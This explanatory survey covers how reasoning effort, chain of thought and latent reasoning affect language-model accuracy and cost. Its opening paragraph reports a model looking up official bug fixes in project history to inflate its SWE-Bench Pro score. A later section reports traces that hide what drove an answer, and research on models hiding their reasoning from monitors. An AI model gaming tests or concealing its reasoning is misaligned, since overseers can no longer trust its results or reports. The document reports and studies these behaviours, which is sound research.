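Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from cheating. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software bugs, included each project's history, which could contain the official fix. Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings.

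### Letting software choose

A router reads each request and chooses how much reasoning to use, so the user doesn't have to. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 with a router that sent some messages to a fast model and others to a reasoning model. This choice is hard to make before the work starts. When Sun and colleagues asked models to read a task and pick the lowest effort that would solve it, the models' choices did not consistently beat random ones.

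With adaptive thinking, the model determines how much to think as it works. In Claude Sonnet 5, every setting except "none" turns this on, and the choice of setting influences how much the model thinks. Adaptive thinking has an advantage over a router because the model can respond to how the work is going.

When a program can check the result, a simpler method is to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues call this laddering. It matched or beat using the highest setting alone for every model and test they tested, and typically cost 25% less on AIME and 42% less on GPQA. Part of its success comes from having a second try, so it should be compared with other methods that use two tries.

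### Choosing a budget from measurements

A user can choose a setting by measuring accuracy and cost on a sample of typical questions. Every question has to count at every setting, or the averages will confuse length with difficulty. If a right answer is worth *V* dollars, and setting *e* succeeds with probability *p*(*e*) at an average cost of *c*(*e*), the best setting maximises

*V* × *p*(*e*) − *c*(*e*).

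A more expensive setting is worthwhile if its extra cost divided by the extra probability of success is less than *V*. Figures from Sun and colleagues for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 113 software tasks illustrate this. Each method allows one retry after a failure.

| First try, then retry | Success | Cost per task | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 | |
| Low, extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | $12 |
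| Extra high, extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | $73 |

If solving a task is worth $10, the best of these choices is two tries at low effort. At $50, the best choice is laddering, and at $100, it is using extra high effort from the start.

If a user has to sit idle while the model works, the cost should include their time. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, extra high effort cost $1.24 in fees. Adding the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, raised the total to $4.62.

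The same method works for choosing a token limit. Zhou and colleagues subtract λ*t*/*t*ₘₐₓ from accuracy, where *t* is the limit, *t*ₘₐₓ is the largest limit tested, and λ is the penalty for using *t*ₘₐₓ tokens, as a fraction of the value of a right answer. With λ = 0.5 and the R1 model's accuracies on AIME, a limit of 2,000 tokens scores 0.378 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.32, 4,000 scores 0.34 and 8,000 scores 0.29. Zhou and colleagues put the best limit at about 6,000, but their own accuracy of 50.2% there gives a score of 0.31, lower than the score at 4,000.

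Small differences between settings may be noise, and the simplest check is to look only at the questions where the result changed. Sol's results differed between high and extra high effort on thirteen Terminal-Bench tasks, with eight worse and five better at extra high. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 58% of the time. The split is therefore no evidence that either setting is more accurate, so high effort is the better choice because it is cheaper.

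## Which tasks gain from reasoning, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 many researchers believed that thinking before answering helped mostly on tasks in mathematics and logic. Their evidence came from ordinary models prompted to write out their steps. In models trained to reason, thinking has since also helped on law exams and factual questions, though much less on some other tasks.

### The view in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough case for this view in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (CoT is short for "chain of thought"). They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1%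 without.

They also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | With steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning about stories and arguments | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came largely from mathematics. Sprague and colleagues split MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Cases with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. Business questions gained, for example, because many involve sums of money. The equals sign is less useful for deciding in advance when a model should think, because it may appear only in the response.

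To find out why reasoning helped so much with calculation, the researchers separated planning from execution. A model first turned each problem into a plan, written as a short program or a set of logical formulas. Then either the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or software ran it. Having a plan explained little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it in software usually helped most.

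The results for GPQA, one of the maths datasets, are probably wrong. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% on it, with or without step-by-step reasoning, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 50.6% even on the harder GPQA Diamond. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics would be about 37 points.

In one set of puzzles, the model reads a story about several people and decides who should do which job. Ten of the 14 models did worse when they wrote out steps, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from 55.2% to 48.8%. But with worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 90.0% with steps and 54.4% without. The puzzles were the same, so the examples evidently gave the model a good procedure that it had lacked. Training can also supply procedures, which is a reason to expect trained reasoning models to gain on more kinds of task than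 models that are only prompted to write out steps.

### What counts as answering without reasoning

The gain from reasoning is a model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy without it, and the accuracy without it is hard to measure. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before the supposedly direct answer.

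Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Each model answered with chain-of-thought prompting and under two baselines, with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks the model for the final answer alone, but its reply is not restricted. In the forced baseline, the software writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply, and the model can add at most 16 tokens.

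Even when told to show no working, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the problems in each maths set and on 32% of BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. One model, asked only for the result of 10 divided by ⅔, began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. About two-thirds of the long maths answers contained a reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. The long answers were also much more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%.

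A simple formula estimates how much this hides. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, *F* its accuracy when forced, and *w* the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought ones, and short answers as accurate as forced ones, the requested baseline is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*. The gain over it is

*C* − [*wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*] = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

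Ariel and colleagues applied this to Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers. But 79% of its requested answers were long, so only 21% were short. The formula predicts a gain over the requested baseline of

0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points,

and the measured gain was 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. Someone who saw only the 2.7 could conclude that written reasoning hardly helps this model, although the model was already reasoning in writing on most of the questions.

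The choice of baseline can also change which of two models appears to gain more. Suppose model A gains 30 points over forced answers and 80% of its requested answers are long, while model B gains 15 points and 10% of its requested answers are long. Measured against requested answers instead, A gains about 6 points and B about 13.5. In the experiment, switching baselines reversed the order for 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching between two prompt templates under the same baseline reversed the order for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

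The formula corrects some of this. On MATH-500, it cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406, but on GSM8K only from 83 to 48. It works especially well for Qwen4-Max because all 80 of that model's sampled long answers contained a reasoning step. Many long answers from other models only restated the question or added other padding. The formula failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where an answer can be long just because it is a long name.

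Some earlier conclusions depend on whether the baseline answers were requested or forced. Researchers have often reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought prompting. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and eight with forced ones. Showing a model five questions with only their answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points under the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from writing out steps, which had given the requested answers a hidden advantage.

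Neither baseline suits every purpose. A company whose users will ask for short answers should test with that request to see what those users will get. A forced baseline removes written reasoning, but starting a model's reply for it can change its answers in other ways. Finding a good baseline is getting harder because the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off.

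This objection mostly doesn't apply to Sprague and colleagues' own tests, where direct answers began within the first 60 characters on average, or roughly 15 tokens. It applies more to the papers they pooled, which may be one reason the pooled gain in mathematics was less than half the gain in their own tests.

### Planning, search and science

The broadest early comparison of trained reasoning models with ordinary ones was Microsoft's *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested five reasoning models and four ordinary ones on eight sets of problems. The problems covered mathematics, science, finding a meeting time, planning the shortest route through a set of cities, satisfying a list of logical conditions, following a maze and working out where places lie on a map. The reasoning models did better on all eight sets. This extends the 2024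 view more than it contradicts it, because most of these tasks also have definite answers reached through explicit steps.

The gains shrank as problems got harder, more in some tasks than in others. In calendar planning, the models wrote longer traces for harder problems and mostly kept their accuracy. In route planning, traces stopped growing at about the sixth difficulty level, and accuracy dropped quickly even for the best models. A likely reason is that a model can check a proposed meeting time against each condition, whereas it can easily add up the length of a route but can't tell from the total whether a shorter route exists.

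Gains also varied within science. All the reasoning models used more tokens on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions than on its physics questions, but answered them less accurately. OpenAI's o1 had also gained much more in physics than in biology. Physics problems usually involve calculation, while many biology questions depend more on what the model knows.

Balachandran and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model could match reasoning models by trying several times. They gave GPT-4o five tries per question and counted a success if any was right. This came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score on GPQA and within 5.5 on the map questions. The gap was much larger in competition mathematics, route planning and logical conditions. But the two tests with small gaps are multiple choice. Five random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time,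 so part of the difference between the tests comes from the answer format.

Repeated sampling raised GPT-4o's score on easy route problems from 42% to 95%, nearly level with o1, but made no significant difference on hard ones. Both results assume a perfect checker to pick out the right answer.

Models that used more tokens did not always score higher than models that used fewer. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores were within 3 points of each other.

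### Recalling facts

A model has little to work out when a question asks for an obscure fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models without search on three sets of factual questions. One set, SimpleQA, asks for single facts, such as who won a particular award in 2010. Another, FRAMES, asks questions that combine facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

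Longer thinking didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 improved at first as its thinking budget grew, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut its reasoning off.

Wrong answers often became more common as reasoning traces grew longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 points as its traces grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one of its traces, a guess that someone received an honour "maybe in 2005" turned into near-certainty as the model referred to a CV and a website it could not access. A benchmark that counts only right answers would not measure this harm.

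Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with information theory. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the trained model contains *I* bits of information about which is right. However long the model thinks, and however many samples it takes,

accuracy ≤ (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*.

For a birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5. Because thinking can only use information the model already contains, a model with 4 bits of information about the birthday can be right at most 59% of the time. For a model with no information, the limit is 12%, but in practice it would do no better than guessing, which is right 0.3% of the time.

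A quick answer often uses less than the bound allows. The next table compares models with thinking off (or at GPT-5's "minimal" setting) and with a modest amount of thinking.

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
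| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with an average of 477 tokens of thinking. It attempted more questions, 56% instead of 45%, and also got 74% of the questions it attempted right, up from 45%. The useful thinking on factual questions therefore seems to come early. Claude Sonnet 4's gain on FRAMES may be small partly because the baseline could also reason before answering, since its prompt asked for the answer on a separate line but didn't forbid working before it.

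The benefit of more thinking depends on access to new information. On 200 hard research questions, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search, and cut its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 points.

### Law exams

The LSAT, the US law school admission test, is the clearest example of a task where reasoning helped only after models were trained to do it. The test measures how well people analyse arguments and read difficult passages, and involves almost no calculation. The 14 models in the 2024 study averaged 65.2% on its logical-reasoning questions when they wrote out steps, and 65.9% when they didn't.

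Ku tested newer models on the April 2025 exam, which took place after every model's training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each missed one. Only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 let users switch thinking off, and doing so lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning. From a starting accuracy of about 98%, an 8-point drop means roughly five times as many errors. The full effect of written reasoning could be larger, because a model without the separate thinking phase may still reason in its visible reply.

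Writing a trace wasn't enough to ensure high accuracy. Two small models distilled from R1 wrote traces in the same format as R1's, but on a larger set of 1,037 questions they scored 57% and 63%, compared with R1's 97.7%. The argument in one question needed a link between playing cards and paper currency. R1 found the link, but the 7-billion-parameter model chose an irrelevant assumption about when playing cards became available.

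Ku also graded traces from 0 to 1 against the official explanations for each answer option. Traces that led to right answers averaged 0.89, and those that led to wrong answers averaged 0.47. Right answers on this exam therefore mostly came with sound reasoning, even though a model could get one in five right by guessing.

### Stock picking and images

In finance, a model gets little feedback on its reasoning. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models in a system that ranks shares, buys ten and bets against ten others. Low reasoning showed no material improvement in returns after costs over the baseline setting in any of nine comparisons, which covered 241 dates. Reasoning made DeepSeek's returns worse in one condition, with masked news, and that result held up when repeated. In other cases, repeating the test sometimes turned a gain into a loss. Returns are noisy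 enough to hide a small benefit, and an exploratory analysis found an exception for portfolios of a different size. The study supports using little reasoning in this system until someone shows a benefit, but it does not support a general rule about finance.

On image tasks, a model may misread the picture and then reason correctly from that mistake. That may be one reason for the mixed results on *CaveBench*, where high effort helped GPT-5.6 Sol but hurt a Gemini model.

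### Losses in other abilities

Training a model to reason can make it worse at other things. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied factual questions) compared distilled reasoning models with the chat models they came from. They used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The other two columns show the share of harmful requests the model refused, first for plain requests and then for "jailbreaks", which disguise the request.

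| Model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | Plain requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.3% | 67.1% | 95.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 54.2% | 58.1% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| The same, thinking off | 37.3% | 44.4% | 88.5% | 9.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 37.3% | 43.8% | 49.4% | 4.9% |
| The same, thinking off | 42.3% | 48.4% | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.8% | 70.5% | 95.6% | 19.5% |
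| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.9% | 71.6% | 89.2% | 28.3% |
| The same, thinking off | 63.2% | 41.2% | 99.2% | 89.1% |

OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B are both built on the Qwen model in the first row. Their loss in following instructions seems to come mainly from the training, not from thinking at answer time. With thinking off, s1.1-32B still scored 42.3% on IFEval, far below the original model's 77.3%.

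In the safety tests, by contrast, OpenThinker refused 46.0% of plain harmful requests with thinking and 88.5% without, so thinking accounts for most of its loss in safety. On the jailbreaks, the researchers judged 80% of the R1 distillation's traces unsafe, compared with 72% of its answers. This model was an exception in resisting jailbreaks better than the Llama model it came from. However, a high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses indiscriminately.

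Shorter reasoning sometimes helped. When s1.1 answered from GPT-4o's summaries of its reasoning traces, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.8% to 69.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to less verbose reasoning, but GPT-4o may also have corrected mistakes as it summarised.

These losses aren't inevitable. DeepSeek's additional training stages made R1 much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. The models with the largest losses were trained on narrow collections of reasoning traces. One of them, s1.1, is a later version of s1, which was trained on only 1,000 examples.

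The table also shows a third baseline problem. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro with thinking on than with it off, but only one point higher than the ordinary Llama model prompted to write out its steps. A model trained to think first may do unusually badly when it can't, so comparing its scores with thinking on and off can exaggerate what the training achieved. This could also have inflated the gains on factual questions and the LSAT.

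### What the gaining tasks have in common

Reasoning helps most when an answer depends on several steps in sequence, and each step gives a definite result that the model can write down and check. This agrees with the theory of what a model can compute in a single pass. It also fits the large gains in mathematics and calendar planning, and the small gains on commonsense questions, where there is usually nothing to calculate.

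The number of steps a question requires doesn't by itself predict how much reasoning helps. Questions in both HotpotQA and FRAMES require combining facts, but the median gain from chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA was 0.7 points, while thinking added 50 points to GPT-5's score on FRAMES. HotpotQA supplies the passages, so the model may be able to connect them in a single pass through the network. On FRAMES, the model has to recall, for example, that Picasso died in 1973 before it can look for an album from that year. The comparison isn't exact, since it involves different models and ways of reasoning.

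GPT-5's gain on SimpleQA is harder to explain, because a question about a single fact has no obvious steps to work through. It may have gained by recalling related facts and comparing several candidate answers. Qwen3-14B gained nothing on the same test, probably because it didn't contain the facts.

On some tasks, putting the reasoning into words lowers accuracy. Ariel and colleagues list a result from Liu and others (2025, not the group behind Dr. GRPO) on artificial grammars, where models judge whether a string of letters fits hidden rules. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy, more for strong models than for a small Llama. The patterns in such strings may be easier for a network to recognise than to state as rules. The experiment asked for direct answers but did not enforce them, so if some models reasoned anyway, the true loss could be larger. Longer thinking caused a different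 problem on the counting and prediction tasks from Gema and colleagues, where it gave irrelevant details more influence.

Instruction following is the most awkward exception, because compliance is easy to check. One IFEval prompt required the response to end with a particular phrase. R1-Distill-Llama-70B planned the content correctly in its trace, but then added "the" to its last sentence and failed. It could have caught the error by comparing that sentence with the instruction, but it was distilled from traces that mostly solve maths and coding problems and contain few examples of such a check.

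## Reasoning that is not written down, 2024 to 2026

A reasoning trace gives a model text to build on, and each token, whatever its content, adds another pass through the network. To find out how much the text and the extra computation each contribute, researchers have tested traces with the content removed but the length unchanged, and traces with the same content at different lengths. Others have built models that carry out some intermediate steps inside the network, without producing text.

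### Dots in place of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to answer after a row of dots. In one task, 3SUM, the network gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both sums end in 0.

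A written solution can list the sum of every pair and look for a third string that cancels it. Twelve strings make 66 pairs, and no pair's sum depends on another's, so the network can use the dots to work on all of them at once. At each dot, one layer can add up a pair, and the next can look for a string that cancels the sum. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, a four-layer network with dots was right every time. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, even with five times as many passes through the training data. On an easier task, counting pairs that cancel, accuracy was 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither.

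The networks learned this from a mix of training examples, half with dots and half with the pair sums written out. Networks trained only on examples with dots scored about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than networks that answered immediately. When the written examples used steps that depended on earlier steps, eight of nine networks failed to learn to use the dots. A dot passes no result forward, so it can't replace a step that needs an earlier result. As Pfau and colleagues point out, a transformer with polynomially many dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

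### Pauses and filler in large models

In 2023, Goyal and others gave models a special "pause" token, whose vector the model learns in training. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the token helped on a range of benchmarks when pretraining included it, but gave mixed results when it was first introduced in fine-tuning. Plain filler such as dots didn't help the commercial models of that time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

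Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and showed the models five examples in the same format. The amount and type of filler vary between the rows below.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3, no filler | With filler | Kimi K2, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
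| Give the last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler in front of the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read yet.

To test whether the models computed anything at the filler positions, the researchers copied DeepSeek-V3's stored internal values at those positions from one question to another. Both questions required adding the same number to a fact, but the facts differed. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in its ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The internal values also showed where some calculations failed. When DeepSeek-V3 added two facts incorrectly, the values at the filler positions usually included both facts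 but not their sum.

The gains on equations are consistent with the idea that dots can't replace serial steps, because these chains were short enough for DeepSeek-V3 to solve nearly a third of them with no filler. With filler, the intermediate results appeared at the same depths in the network as in a single pass, but spread over more positions. Filler therefore seems to give a model more room to compute at its normal depth. It doesn't help with a calculation too long for that depth, which is why the networks that He and colleagues trained to track shuffles did no better than guessing when filler replaced their written results.

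### The same content in more words

A 2024 study by Jin and others found that models did better when the steps in worked examples were made longer. Even some incorrect rationales helped if they were long enough. But the added text included instructions to reread the question and check the work, so length was not the only change.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to vary only the length of the response. They sampled many responses from each of 25 models and paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long to the same question. A judge model confirmed that the two followed the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models (95% interval −1.0 to 0.0) and 1.9 points more accurate for five models distilled from R1. For five ordinary models, the difference was 0.4 points,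 well within the noise.

The content of the extra text mattered more than its length. For the R1 distillations, responses that benefited from being longer more often used the extra text to check a result or test it in the original problem. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference in any group of models.

Wang and Reid also padded short, correct solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, this changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Solutions of similar length that explained the reasoning more fully gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. So padding adds little when a solution already includes the reasoning steps, whereas the filler in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues took the place of those steps.

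The paired comparison measures wordiness more than the value of long thinking. Because both responses must follow the same plan, it leaves out cases where a model used the extra length to abandon a bad approach and find a better one. Such changes of approach may be the main reason long traces help on hard problems.

### Whether a trace names what decided the answer

A trace can contain sound and useful steps but omit the reason the model chose its answer. Researchers test for this by adding something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. For instance, they might make option A the answer to every worked example. If the model switches to A on a new question, they check whether its trace mentions the pattern.

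As Brauer and colleagues recount, Turpin and others found in 2023 that models under this kind of influence wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention it. Chen and others later gave reasoning models hints about the answer. When the models relied on a hint, the share of traces that mentioned it was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. Arcuschin and others found similar rationalisation in ordinary comparison questions with no planted bias.

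Another approach, which Lanham and others used in 2023, is to cut a trace short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after someone deletes half the trace, the model probably didn't need that half. These tests can mislead when the edited trace still ends with the original answer. If someone changes 96 to 106 in the middle of the pen solution but leaves "127" at the end, a model that answers 127 may have ignored the steps or just copied the last number. Wang and Reid cite a 2026 paper by Garcia that identifies this problem.

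A trace can be necessary for reaching an answer and still leave out what decided it, because it only has to contain the results that later steps need. A model has to write down the intermediate numbers in a calculation too long for one pass, but it can notice a hint in one pass without having to mention it. Emmons and others argue for the same reason that traces are most useful for monitoring when the task is too hard to do without one. In their tests, models struggled to hide their reasoning on such tasks unless they had considerable help.

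### Feeding hidden states back in

A language model chooses each token using a vector at the top of the network, called the hidden state, but normally feeds only the token back in as input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that feeds back the whole hidden state instead.

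Let *h*ₜ be the hidden state at position *t*. Normally the software uses it to pick a token *x*ₜ₊₁, and the next input is that token's vector, *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁). While Coconut is reasoning, the next input is *h*ₜ itself. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to writing ordinary tokens.

The model learns this in stages from written solutions. For the pen problem, it would first train on the complete solution. Next, two continuous thoughts would replace the first step, and the model would learn to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Then four thoughts would replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps were left. Training doesn't specify what the thoughts should contain and only shapes them to help predict the text that follows.

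Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and ProsQA. ProsQA is a set of logic questions about invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus") in which many chains of facts do not lead to the answer.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
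| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| The same stages, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| The same stages, with nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to a kind of search, in which a hidden state can hold several categories while a written step commits the model to one. In one question, when they made the model continue in words after a single thought, it gave its most likely next category a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch and went on to solve the problem.

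The last two rows weaken this explanation. A model that went through the same stages without continuous thoughts did almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain there came from gradually removing the written steps. The GSM8K results are better evidence for continuous thoughts, which beat pause tokens by 10 points. They scored 9 points below written steps, but used six thoughts in place of about 25 tokens of text.

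Training Coconut also requires written solutions, and it is hard to parallelise because each thought needs its own pass before the next can begin. CODI, a successor, trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both methods on models of up to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

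### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds computation before each token by running some of the network's layers several times. Models that do this are also called looped transformers. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) applied it to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters.

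Huginn has three parts: two opening layers *P*, a block *R* of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers *C*. For an input text *x* and *r* loops, it computes

*e* = *P*(*x*),

*s*₀ = random noise,

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1 to *r*,

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ),

where *p* gives the probabilities for the next token. Each loop takes the previous state *s*ᵢ₋₁ and returns an improved one. The block also receives *e* every time, so that later loops still have direct access to the input. Starting from noise encourages the model to reach the same result wherever it begins.

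During training on about 800 billion tokens, the number of loops varied randomly and averaged 32, which prepared the model for different amounts of computation. To save memory, the training traced errors back through only the last eight loops. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the hidden states became nearly identical for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops did no better than one.

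The next table compares Huginn with a model that had the same layers and training data but ran the middle block only once. SciQ tests science facts, ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions, and HellaSwag requires picking the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | Twin, 180 billion tokens | Huginn, 180 billion, 32 loops | Huginn, 800 billion, 1 loop | Huginn, 800 billion, 32 loops |
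|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 73.2% | 80.6% | 47.1% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.0% | 29.2% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| HellaSwag | 37.3% | 48.8% | 29.3% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 1.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 34.8% |

After training on the same amount of text, Huginn scored five times as high as its twin on GSM8K. The two models had the same data and number of parameters, but Huginn used far more computation. The one-loop column makes looping look more valuable than it is, because Huginn had learned to rely on many loops. On GSM8K, Huginn also saw worked examples and wrote out its steps, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

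The number of useful loops varied by task. Geiping and colleagues report that the model's HellaSwag score was close to its best after 8 loops, while its scores on GSM8K and programming kept improving. On ARC-Challenge, extra loops stopped helping after 8 to 12 when the prompt had no examples and after about 32 when it had 25 to 50, presumably because the model had more information to process.

Looping doesn't give a model more facts. Huginn scored 38.2% on a set of science questions, and 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka summarises, found that repeating layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step maths.

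### How deep a looped model is

A model with *k* layers that loops through all of them *L* times applies *k* × *L* layers to each token. If *a* layers come before the loop and *b* after it, the effective depth is

*a* + *kL* + *b*.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 × 2 = 44 |
| Huginn, at 32 loops | 8 | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 × 4 = 192 |

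Writing tokens still adds far more depth than looping. An ordinary model with 64 layers that writes 1,000 tokens applies 64,000 layers in sequence. To match this before its first token, Huginn would need (64,000 − 4) / 4 = 15,999 loops. However, each loop passes its whole state to the next, while a written trace passes on only the chosen tokens. Using both methods multiplies the depth, so Huginn applies 132,000 layers in sequence if it writes 1,000 tokens at 32 loops each.

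Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "opaque serial depth" for the amount of serial computation a model does between one readable token and the next. Adding loops increases this depth, but a longer trace leaves it almost unchanged.

Looping reduces the storage needed for a model's parameters but doesn't reduce computation. Huginn's repeating block has 1.5 billion parameters, so running it 32 times takes as much computation as running 48 billion parameters once, and the rest of the model brings the total to about 50 billion. An ordinary model of Huginn's size could write about 14 tokens with the computation Huginn uses for one. Each loop also takes time and, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, normally stores its own attention data, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Huginn could share that storage between loops with little loss in performance, but Nanbeige's developers found that sharing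 made their model worse. They settled on two passes because further ones brought little improvement.

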